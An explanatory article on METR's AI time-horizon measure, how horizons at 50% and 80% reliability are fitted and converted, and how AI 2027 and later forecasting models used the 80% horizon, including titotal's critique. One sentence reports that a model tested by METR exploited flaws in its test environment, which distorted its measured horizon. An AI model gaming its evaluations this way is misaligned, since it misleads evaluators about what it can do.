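# How AI timeline forecasters use time horizons at different reliability levels

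## What a time horizon measures and how the reliability level changes it

A time horizon expresses an AI system's capability as a length of human working time. It is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a statistical model predicts that the AI will succeed at a chosen rate. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit, introduced the measure in 2025 in a paper by Kwa, West and colleagues, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. If the trend held for real software work, AI could automate many month-long tasks within five years. People forecasting when AI will automate programming quickly adopted the measure.

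The chosen success rate is called the reliability level. METR publishes horizons at two levels, 50% and 80%, and the same AI has a much shorter horizon at 80%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, METR's first figures were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Forecasters who extend the trend into the future therefore have to choose which horizon to use. The timelines forecast behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, used the 80% horizon. That choice changes the forecast date and makes the forecast depend on a number that METR measures less well than the 50% horizon.

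### From timed tasks to a fitted curve

METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. METR (2026) introduced the Time Horizon 1.1 suite in January, along with new estimates for 14 models. The suite has 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

METR measures the human time for a task by paying skilled professionals to attempt it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would the ordinary mean. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says these professionals have about five years of experience on average. They have no prior familiarity with the tasks, so the measured time is closer to what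 a new hire would need than to what someone who knows the code would need. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-examination of METR's data, reports that METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those.

Each AI then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. How long the AI takes is irrelevant. METR plots the success rates against the logarithm of human time, so that going from one minute to two covers the same distance as going from one hour to two, and fits an S-shaped logistic curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve is:

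probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR fits two numbers for each AI. The first, h, is the 50% horizon: when t equals h the fraction comes to one half. The second, β, is the slope, which sets how fast success falls off as tasks lengthen. Each doubling of task length divides the AI's odds of success by 2^β. Turning the equation around gives the horizon at any reliability level p:

p-horizon = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

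### Converting one reliability level into another

Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was about five times shorter than the 50% horizon. At p = 0.8 the term in brackets is one quarter, so a fivefold gap requires (1/4)^(1/β) = 1/5, which gives β ≈ 0.86. An AI with that slope and a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours. The same formula gives 47 minutes at 90% and 3 minutes at 99%.

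The last two figures are extrapolations of the fitted curve into a region where METR's suite has too few tasks to check it, and they depend heavily on the slope. The table applies the formula to the same 10-hour horizon with three slopes, all within the range implied by METR's fits to actual models.

| Slope (β) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10 hours | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 17 seconds |
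| 0.86 | 10 hours | 2 hours | 47 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1.00 | 10 hours | 2.5 hours | 67 minutes | 6 minutes |

At 80% the three answers differ by a factor of two and a half. At 99% they differ by a factor of about twenty.

If the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same pace, the gap between them can be converted into a delay. In METR's original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was four times its 80% horizon, a gap of two doublings. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* therefore estimates that if a model could complete a task 50% of the time in early 2025, a later model would complete it 80% of the time about 14 months afterwards. A fivefold gap is 2.3 doublings, or roughly 16 months at that pace.

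Whether an AI succeeds at a task of a given length depends partly on which task it is and partly on luck from one run to the next. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, passed every attempt on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who can tell in advance which tasks the AI handles well would see a success rate far above 50% on those. Similarly, an 80% horizon doesn't mean that the AI will get any given task of that length right four times out of five.

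### Why the 80% horizon is the softer number

Because h and β determine the entire curve, METR never estimates the 80% point separately. Thomas Kwa, first author of the 2025 paper, wrote in a later METR note on the method's limits that the 80% horizon had been "kind of an afterthought", a check that the trend did not depend on the 50% level. With this method, an AI's 80% horizon can fall when the AI gets better at very long tasks, even though it has become no worse at anything. The new successes flatten the curve, so it crosses the 80% line at a shorter task length.

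Failures on very short tasks also flatten the curve. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a few seconds or minutes, but models occasionally fail them. The fitting method heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions, so a 90% success rate where the curve predicted 99.9% is enough to lower the slope. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, measured the effect in a research note that METR published in March 2026. He took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest 50% horizon, and changed every attempt at a task under 15 minutes to a success. This hypothetical model is at least as good as the real one on every task, but its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The real model's 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, so its two horizons differed by a factor of about ten, which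 corresponds to a slope near 0.6. The curve's sensitivity to a few failures on easy tasks may explain much of the difference between that factor and the earlier factor of five.

The same note explains an error that METR had corrected on 3 March. The fitting procedure had included a regularization term, a penalty that pushed every slope towards zero and so made every curve too shallow. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, while 80% horizons generally became longer. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, cites METR's March figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the original suite as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. The first published values were 59 and 15 minutes, so both changed in the direction expected from the correction.

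Barry also tried other curves. Some allowed for a small chance of failure on even the easiest task, some had thicker tails, and some dropped the fixed S-shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. He also estimated that correcting for errors in the human times would raise 80% horizons by about 20%, with a plausible range of 0% to 50%. Nearly all of these adjustments suggest that METR's published 80% horizons are too low. Barry thought the selection of tasks was a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, because it alone can shift a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

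His most useful result for forecasters is that, of the methods he tested, a curve with a single slope shared by all the AIs best predicted groups of tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope beat METR's standard method on all but one of twelve measures of accuracy. With a shared slope, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every model by construction. The 80% trend is therefore the 50% trend divided by a constant, and it gives no separate information about whether AI is becoming more reliable. In Barry's fit to Opus 4.6, after a correction for noisy task times, the two horizons were 7 hours 51 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes, a ratio of 5.2, which is very close to the original factor of five.

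Nguyen and Fithian estimated from data how the difficulty of a task for an AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A small gain in ability can therefore lengthen a horizon from 2 minutes to 30. The 80% horizons of many 2025 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell in this range, so part of their apparent growth may reflect only small gains in ability.

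### A claim that 80% horizons are ten times too long

Early in 2026, the LessWrong post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argued that there was a large error in the opposite direction. It refitted the METR data with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. It found that tasks that take people the same time vary greatly in how hard they are for an AI, so "80% success" can mean two things. The "typical" horizon is the length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a task drawn at random.

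The typical and marginal horizons agree at 50%, where unusually hard and unusually easy tasks cancel out, but they differ at 80%, because an easy task can add at most 20 percentage points to the success rate while a hard one can subtract up to 80. The author estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical 80% horizon at 21 minutes and its marginal one at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's original figure of 15 minutes. The author argued that METR was computing roughly the typical horizon while users cared about the marginal one, and concluded that the published 80% figures overstated ability about tenfold.

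The post also projected when AI would reach two horizons: one month, and 125 years, a threshold associated with the automation of coding in a later model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. The dates depend on how ability grows. Linear growth in ability means that the horizon doubles at a constant rate, here every 4.3 months. Quadratic growth makes it superexponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The power-law curve can bend either way, and in this fit it was superexponential too. These are the average predicted dates:

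| Horizon reached | Growth in ability | 50% level | 80%, typical | 80%, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Linear | Sep 2028 | Feb 2029 | Oct 2030 |
| 1 month | Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Feb 2028 | Jan 2029 |
| 1 month | Power law | Jan 2028 | Apr 2028 | Jun 2029 |
| 125 years | Linear | Jul 2032 | Dec 2032 | Aug 2034 |
| 125 years | Quadratic | Dec 2029 | Feb 2030 | Dec 2030 |
| 125 years | Power law | Jun 2030 | Sep 2030 | Sep 2031 |

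The author remarked that even a tenfold error changes the timeline by no more than about a year. This holds for the two superexponential curves, where the typical and marginal dates are 10 to 14 months apart, but under linear growth the gap is 20 months. The choice of growth curve changes the date of the 125-year horizon more than the choice between the typical and marginal definitions does. At the 50% level, the linear and quadratic dates are more than two and a half years apart, though both curves fit the existing data about equally well.

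Kwa replied in the comments that the post had misdescribed METR's method. METR fits its curve to all the attempts on all the tasks and doesn't calculate an average difficulty for each task length. The shape of the curve therefore already reflects the spread in difficulty, and the result is closer to the marginal horizon than to the typical one. For a model he took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the post's figures were 110 minutes for the typical horizon and 5 minutes for the marginal one. Kwa expected a proper correction for noise in the human times to raise METR's number.

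Barry agreed but had a competing result. His own Bayesian model used the marginal definition and produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. He suspected that the tasks with no human timings caused the difference. The post had treated guessed times as exact, so errors in the guesses looked like real variation in difficulty, which lowered the marginal horizon. He noted that only about five of the thirty longest tasks had measured times.

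The author conceded the main point, that it had been wrong to say METR's approach computes the typical horizon. The author still doubted that it computes the marginal one, which strictly requires averaging over the spread in difficulty, and called it "something else entirely". The concession greatly weakened the charge of a tenfold overstatement. Still, two competent analysts used the same definition on much the same data, and one got 80% horizons roughly ten times shorter than METR's while the other got horizons twice as long as METR's. The author concluded that estimates at this reliability level mostly reflect the assumptions that go into them.

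### Horizons and doubling times in late 2026

By the spring of 2026, the best models had become too capable for METR's task suite to measure reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing suite. Cheating also made measurement harder in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The model exploited flaws in the test environment so often that its measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators counted those attempts.

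The growth rate has been less sensitive to the human time estimates than the individual horizons have. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) adjusted the human times to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that nobody completed. None of the variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong.

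Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026; the full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline horizons are at the 50% reliability level. If the week means 40 hours at 50%, the 80% horizon would be about 8 hours using the usual factor of five, or about 4 hours using the slope that METR fitted to Opus 4.6. Both 80% figures are conversions, not measurements. If models share the same slope, the 80% horizon would also double every 3.6 months, and a fivefold gap between the levels would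 amount to about eight months of progress, half of what it was in early 2025.

A working week is well beyond the 16-hour limit METR set in May. The new suite includes much longer tasks, but the human completion times for them are estimates, and estimates like these caused most of the problems in the dispute over the 80% horizon.

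## How AI 2027 turned an 80% horizon into a forecast date

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), one of the research supplements to AI 2027, estimated when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, far faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, and Nikola Jurkovic was then at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR. Under their definition, the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget, and each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

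The supplement has two methods. The simpler one, "time horizon extension", calculates how long the trend will take to get from the current 80% horizon to the horizon a superhuman coder would need. A simulation repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn from ranges each forecaster chose, and the spread of the results is the forecast.

### The current horizon and the required horizon

The starting value is 15 minutes, the 80% horizon METR first published for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The simulation treats it as exact. METR's later correction to about 20 minutes would have moved the forecast by less than two months.

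The required horizon matters much more, and the two forecasters disagreed about it. Lifland first estimated that an AI would need a horizon of about 6 months on real engineering work, measured by how long the best people would take. Lifland then raised the figure to 10 years for METR's tests, with an 80% interval from 1 month to 1,200 years. (An 80% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true value. It is unrelated to the 80% reliability level.) Part of the increase accounts for difficulties that METR's tasks mostly leave out, above all the lack of clear feedback on whether the work is going well. The rest accounts for the people METR timed, who were competent but not the best in the field and didn't know the code. On a few problems from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people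 who maintained it.

Jurkovic required a horizon of only 1.5 months, with an interval from 16 hours to 4,000 hours. The main argument was that METR's human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might outperform people at many coding tasks well before its horizon reached years. The 90-minute figure is weak support for this. Kwa and colleagues paid the testers to work for up to 8 hours and expected them to have a horizon of around 8 hours. They thought the measured value was artificially low because their payment scheme rewarded contractors for guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to another task. The figure is also a 50% horizon, while Jurkovic's threshold is an 80% horizon.

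### Why 80%

Lifland began his reasoning about the reliability level with a hypothetical AI that replaces an entire engineering staff and whose abilities are spread across tasks as evenly as those of the best human engineers. Such an AI would need a success rate somewhat below 50%. The required rate is this low because of how METR times its tasks and because Lifland and Jurkovic added the condition that an AI succeeds only if it finishes at least as quickly and cheaply as a person would.

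Suppose METR rates a task at 10 hours, the geometric mean of the successful human times. If those times follow a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the geometric mean is also the median, so half of the people who succeeded took more than 10 hours. METR leaves failed attempts out of the rating. If half of all human attempts fail, only a quarter succeed within 10 hours, and an AI exactly as good as the humans would score 25% with that time limit. This example is realistic because the human success rate on METR's longer tasks was often below 50%. Lifland added that the times might be less skewed than a lognormal distribution, in which case the geometric mean would be below the median and even fewer people would finish within the rated time.

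The AIs of early 2025 were much less well-rounded. Lifland guessed that an AI with a 40% success rate at human cost and speed would reach only 45% to 50% if it could take ten times as long. An engineer who runs over the expected time usually finishes later, but this AI would never finish about half of its tasks, so a company could not rely on it for all of its coding. For AIs like these, Lifland thought the threshold might have to be 90% or more. A superhuman coder would be more well-rounded, since it would have to be very good at planning and correcting its mistakes. Lifland therefore settled on 80%, which "seems roughly right" and was convenient because METR reported it.

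The argument for a level below 50% depends on the time limit, which METR doesn't impose. Without the limit, a person who eventually finishes counts as a success, so the human success rate rises. Lifland and Jurkovic had already addressed this mismatch. They argued that METR's AI runs cost much less than human labour, so the extra condition would not have changed METR's results. That was reasonable in early 2025, when more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published later in 2025, spells out the condition. The AI must work as fast as the median person at the company who does similar work, and it must use the same share of the computing power set aside for automation as the share of human coders who would be on the task.

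The forecasters fixed the reliability level at 80% without modelling any uncertainty in it, partly for simplicity and partly because changing the level can be modelled as changing the required horizon. METR usually finds that the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon. At that ratio, requiring a 10-year horizon at 80% is the same as requiring a 50-year horizon at 50%, and Jurkovic's 1.5 months at 80% becomes 7.5 months at 50%. A factor of five makes little difference to Lifland's interval for the required horizon, which spans a factor of about 15,000, but it matters more for Jurkovic's, which spans a factor of 250. The substitution is unreliable at levels such as 99%, where the conversion depends heavily on the slope.

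### From doublings to months

Both forecasters used a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. They weighed three figures: METR's 7 months for 2019 to 2025, its 3.5 months for the period since 2024, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real problems in open-source software. Kwa and colleagues distrusted the last figure because the human time estimates for the easiest problems were too short, which understates the horizons of weaker models and makes growth look faster than it was. All three figures are for 50% horizons, but the 80% horizon had grown at about the same pace.

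The simulation then picks a shape for the growth curve. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to subexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% more. Jurkovic's probabilities were 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively. These probabilities describe the trend before accounting for AI speeding up AI research.

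Two arguments favoured the superexponential curve. The trend seemed to have sped up since 2024, though there were few data points, and for people the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than that from one-day to two-day tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, proposed the 10% figure in March 2025 in a comment on METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where he also mentioned calculations with Lifland that pointed to 2028 for artificial general intelligence. The near-even split was a compromise. In AXRP's 2026 interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled thinking that growth should probably be superexponential, but being unsure how much evidence supported this and knowing that many others disagreed.

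If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take:

total months = T · (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

This is the formula in the simulation's code, according to titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a long review by a pseudonymous computational physicist. With T = 4.5 and r = 0.9, the first three doublings take 4.5, 4.05 and 3.6 months. The supplement counts horizons in working time, with 160 hours to a month and 2,000 to a year. Jurkovic's threshold is therefore 240 hours, which is 960 times the starting 15 minutes, or about 9.9 doublings. Lifland's is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the start, which takes about 16.3 doublings. The table shows the central case for each forecaster before any adjustments, counting from March 2025:

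| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Constant pace | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic: 1.5 months | 9.9 | 45 months (Dec 2028) | 29 months (Aug 2027) | 71 months (Feb 2031) |
| Lifland: 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months (Apr 2031) | 37 months (Apr 2028) | 168 months (Mar 2039) |

Lifland's threshold is 83 times as long as Jurkovic's. If the horizon doubled at a constant pace, the longer threshold would delay the forecast date by more than two years. On the superexponential curve it adds only eight months, because the later doublings are so quick that the sixteenth takes less than a month. The total time on that curve can never exceed 45 months, however long the required horizon, and this is one of titotal's main objections to the method.

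### Cost, secrecy and AI-assisted research

Three adjustments turn these totals into a forecast. An AI that reaches the required horizon at human cost and speed is not yet a superhuman coder, so the forecasters added time for it to become 30 times faster and cheaper. They estimated that this would take 6.9 months, then cut the estimate to 4 months (with an interval from half a month to 30 months) because the AIs in METR's tests were already several times faster and cheaper than people. Lifland later found that the 6.9-month estimate had mistakenly treated the requirement as one about speed and cost, rather than speed and the number of copies. With this corrected, the two datasets Lifland had used gave about 8 months and 22 months.

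The forecasters' second adjustment moved the date 1.2 months earlier, with an interval from a week to 6 months, because METR tested publicly released models and a company may have better ones that it hasn't released.

The largest adjustment allows for AI that speeds up AI research before it can fully automate coding. The forecasters assumed that better algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024 and more computing power for the other half. They then estimated how much faster algorithmic progress would be once a superhuman coder existed. Lifland's median was 8.5 times and Jurkovic's was 5.5. The simulation gradually raises the speed of algorithmic progress from its present value to the estimated one as AI gets closer to being a superhuman coder.

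The code for AI 2027's forecast made the multiplier for AI research progress rise too early. The forecasters had meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, which is the gain from AI, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. In their example, where the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, the halfway value should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. Fixing the error makes the median forecast date about nine months later.

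Lifland's central case reached the required horizon in April 2028 on the superexponential curve and in 2031 at a constant pace, but the simulated median for a superhuman coder was August 2027. The adjustments for cost and unreleased models together pushed the date back by nearly three months, so the earlier median must come mostly from the adjustment for AI-assisted research.

### Where 80% enters the second method

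Lifland gave significantly more weight to the other method, "benchmarks and gaps", because it models the differences between test tasks and real work one at a time, whereas the first method uses a single number, the required horizon, to cover them all. The second method starts by forecasting when AI will score 1.5 on five tasks from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the best human could achieve about this score with 8 hours per task, and extrapolating past scores put the date in 2026. The method then adds the time needed to close a series of gaps between that AI and a superhuman coder.

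Both ends of the first gap are defined at 80% reliability. To close it, an AI must complete well-specified software projects that take people about a month, with 80% reliability and at human cost and speed. For the starting point, Lifland guessed that an AI with a score of 1.5 would have 60% reliability on 8-hour tasks. Because METR's 50% horizon was five times as long as its 80% horizon, Lifland estimated that moving from 60% to 80% would shorten the horizon by a factor of about 3.5, and chose a median of roughly 2.5 hours. METR's curve with the usual slope gives a factor of 3.1, so the rough conversion was sound.

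Lifland's median for this gap was 18 months of progress at the 2024 pace, with an interval from 2 to 144 months. The medians for the other gaps add up to about 24 months:

| Remaining gap | Lifland's median |
|---|---|
| Working in large codebases | 3 months |
| Working without ready-made tests or detailed instructions | 6 months |
| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 months |
| Learning the company's own specialised work | 1.7 months |
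| Becoming 30 times faster, with 30 times as many copies | 6.9 months |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 months |

The later milestones keep the 80% requirement, but the forecasters estimated the time between them mostly by judgment. The measured 80% horizon therefore has less influence in the second method than in the first, where the whole calculation starts from it. The second method also applies the speedup from AI-assisted research, using the same faulty code.

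### The April and May 2025 forecasts

The forecasters published their results in April 2025, and Lifland revised both methods on 7 May. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed professional forecasters' estimates to the second method. The table gives the median date for a superhuman coder, with the 80% interval in brackets.

| Method | Jurkovic, April | FutureSearch, April | Lifland, April | Lifland, May |
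|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none | Aug 2027 (Oct 2025 to 2039) | Feb 2029 (Apr 2026 to 2052) |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | Dec 2028 (Dec 2025 to after 2050) | Mar 2030 (Feb 2026 to 2095) |

The long upper tails make the medians later than the most likely year, which was 2026 in Lifland's April version of the time-horizon method and 2027 after the May revision.

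None of the May revisions changed the reliability level. The biggest revision, which modeled diminishing returns to software research more accurately, shifted the time-horizon method's forecast by 13 months. Making superexponential growth less likely at first and more likely as horizons lengthen shifted it by a further 5 months. Peter Johnson, an outside critic, had suggested or inspired all of the revisions.

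The forecasters' overall predictions, which were separate from both methods, allowed for outside influences such as geopolitics and the economy, and were later. In April, Lifland's median was 2030 (2026 to after 2050), Jurkovic's was 2028 (2026 to 2040) and FutureSearch's was 2033 (2027 to after 2050). The supplement doesn't show how the forecasters got from the simulations to these dates.

The May revision still contained the coding error. With that fixed too, the median of Lifland's time-horizon method moved to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was about 30%, down from about 55% in the original version, according to AI Futures Project. In December 2025 the group replaced both methods with the model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous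 model had.

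## Titotal's critique, the authors' reply and the models that followed

In June 2025, titotal published a critique of the timelines supplement, mainly objecting that its superexponential growth curve had little support in theory or data and produced an early date almost regardless of what METR measured. Titotal did not object to the forecasters' choice of 80% reliability and used 80% horizons throughout. Most of the critique was written before titotal saw Lifland's May revision, but titotal thought that most of the objections still applied to it.

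### A curve that reaches infinity

All the doublings on the supplement's superexponential curve together take at most 45 months, which is the first doubling time divided by the 10% reduction (4.5 ÷ 0.1). Titotal rearranged the formula for the total time to give the horizon at any date. With the supplement's central values, the horizon after t months is:

horizon = starting horizon × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

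As t approaches 45 months, counted from March 2025, the term in brackets shrinks to zero and the horizon grows without limit. This happens in December 2028 whatever the starting horizon, which only multiplies the result. After that the formula stops making sense, and titotal got a complex number when he entered 2030.

A Reddit user tested this by changing the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because many of the simulations don't use the superexponential curve. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, which add more than 13 years at a constant pace. On the superexponential curve, they add only about eight months to Lifland's central case, from 37 months to just under 45.

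Titotal accepted that such a curve might work as an approximation over a short period, but wanted a reason to prefer it to the many other curves that grow faster than an exponential. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes about 60% as long as going from one-day to two-day tasks. Titotal doubted that the later step would be easier. An amateur with tutorials can often do a week-long job, while a year-long one needs someone with years of experience, and language models have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Titotal also considered the faster trend since 2024 weak evidence, because it could be a one-time gain from training models to act as agents.

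The supplement also mentioned the idea that a superhuman AI should have an infinite horizon, but didn't rely on it. METR bases horizons on the share of tasks an AI completes, regardless of how well people would do. An AI that beats people at every task length would therefore still have a finite 80% horizon if its success rate eventually fell below 80% on longer tasks.

Titotal also objected to the adjustment for AI-assisted research, which speeds up every curve, so even the supplement's "exponential" case grows faster than an exponential. Applied to past years, the formula implies that AI progress was 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI tools was 3% to 30%.

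### Six curves and their dates

Titotal drew six curves that a forecaster could defend, without endorsing any of them, to show how little the data constrained the choice of curve. The table gives the dates when each curve reaches the 80% horizons that the two forecasters required.

| Curve | Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter, starting from the 2024–25 pace | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
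| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's inputs and AI-assisted research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradually accelerating curve fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The fourth curve is titotal's own alternative. It fits METR's data about as well as a fitted version of the superexponential curve, with the same number of free parameters. By 2030 it gives a horizon of a few months, while the superexponential curve has already reached infinity.

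Later evidence rules out the two fastest curves. They reach an 80% horizon of 1.5 working months (240 hours) in mid-2026, but the conversions from reported 50% horizons suggest only 4 to 8 hours in late 2026. The levelling-off curve also looks doubtful. Growth should have slowed noticeably this close to its 10-hour ceiling, but reported doubling times have shortened.

### Mistakes involving the reliability level

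Several of titotal's smaller points concern the horizons. The simulation used a fixed starting horizon of 15 minutes and left out the error range shown on METR's graph. A graph on the AI 2027 website put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 30 minutes instead of 15. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, posted a graph of 50% horizons labelled as 80% horizons and corrected it when titotal pointed out the error. A later version of the graph showed a 50% curve, but the supplement's model had only projected 80% horizons. The caption also listed each doubling as 15% easier than the one before, while the model used 10%.

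These mistakes affected how readers judged the forecast more than they affected its date. Starting from 30 minutes removes one doubling, which takes 4.5 months at a constant pace and about one month in Lifland's superexponential case. Even replacing the 80% horizon with the 50% one, without changing the required horizon, would bring that case forward by only about two months. More seriously, Alexander and Kokotajlo had plotted new AI models on the public graph and treated a good fit as weak evidence for the forecast. Lifland told titotal that the curve was only "meant to give a rough sense" of the model. He then compared the curve with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the AI 2027 story, and agreed that it didn't represent them.

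The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", also worked differently from how it was presented. Its simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves instead of the date from the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. The fit gave early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

### The reply

Lifland replied the same day, also on behalf of Kokotajlo, and they awarded titotal a $500 bounty. They apologised for the graph and agreed that the write-up should have explained both the hand-adjusted RE-Bench dates and the faster-than-exponential growth in the "exponential" case. They thought it plausible that the model should not include RE-Bench at all. They also dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, which was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training. Titotal had shown that these shorter delays would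 make the recent trend look faster than it was.

The authors still thought superexponential growth was plausible, mainly because of very long tasks. Going from a 100-year horizon to a 1,000-year one seemed much easier than going from 1 day to 10 days, but they were less sure about going from 1 week to 10 weeks. This is why Lifland delayed the superexponential growth in the May revision. They conceded that their choice of function was "fairly arbitrary", though they found titotal's alternative less plausible. They estimated that without any built-in superexponential growth, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be significantly lower but still above 10%.

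The broader disagreement was about whether to publish such a model. Titotal wanted strong theory or a demonstrated fit to past data before anyone made decisions based on it. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that no model could include all the important factors and also have data for each. They thought theirs was the "least bad" available and that publishing it exposed their reasoning to this kind of criticism. A LessWrong commenter objected that when forecasters choose both the function and its sensitive inputs by feel, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland accepted that the number of free inputs was a reason to distrust the model, but said that the modelling had changed his and Kokotajlo's views.

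The reply defended the curve with intuitions about very long tasks and offered no new measurements. Titotal was right that the data didn't support this particular curve, but the data couldn't single out a slower curve either.

### The AI Futures Model

The model that AI Futures Project released in December 2025 was still based mainly on METR's time-horizon trend. It forecasts when a company will have an Automated Coder, which the group later described as an AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. The model first relates the time horizon to effective compute, the computing power that would be needed to train an equally capable AI with present-day methods. It extends that relationship to the time horizon required of an Automated Coder to estimate the effective compute needed. It then simulates when a company will reach that level, given the growth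 of its computing power, its staff and the help it receives from AI.

The reliability level is still 80%. Kokotajlo's median for the required 80% horizon was 3 years, and discussions of the model also cite a median of 125 years. If the horizon kept doubling every 5.5 months, the rate the group then used, it would take about two and a half years to grow from 3 years to 125. Kokotajlo said he was unsure about the threshold and asked whether one month at 80% would be enough or whether it would take 100 years.

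With every input at Lifland's median, AI 2027's time-horizon method had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder on the superexponential curve. The new model gave December 2031. The group attributed the five years to these changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI-assisted research before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly horizon growth | 1 year |
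| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Treating computing power for experiments as a separate limit | 1 year |

About 0.6 years of the delay came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected from the old inputs. The group acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.5 had done well on the 50% horizon, but the forecasting model used only 80% horizons, so that result didn't affect the forecast.

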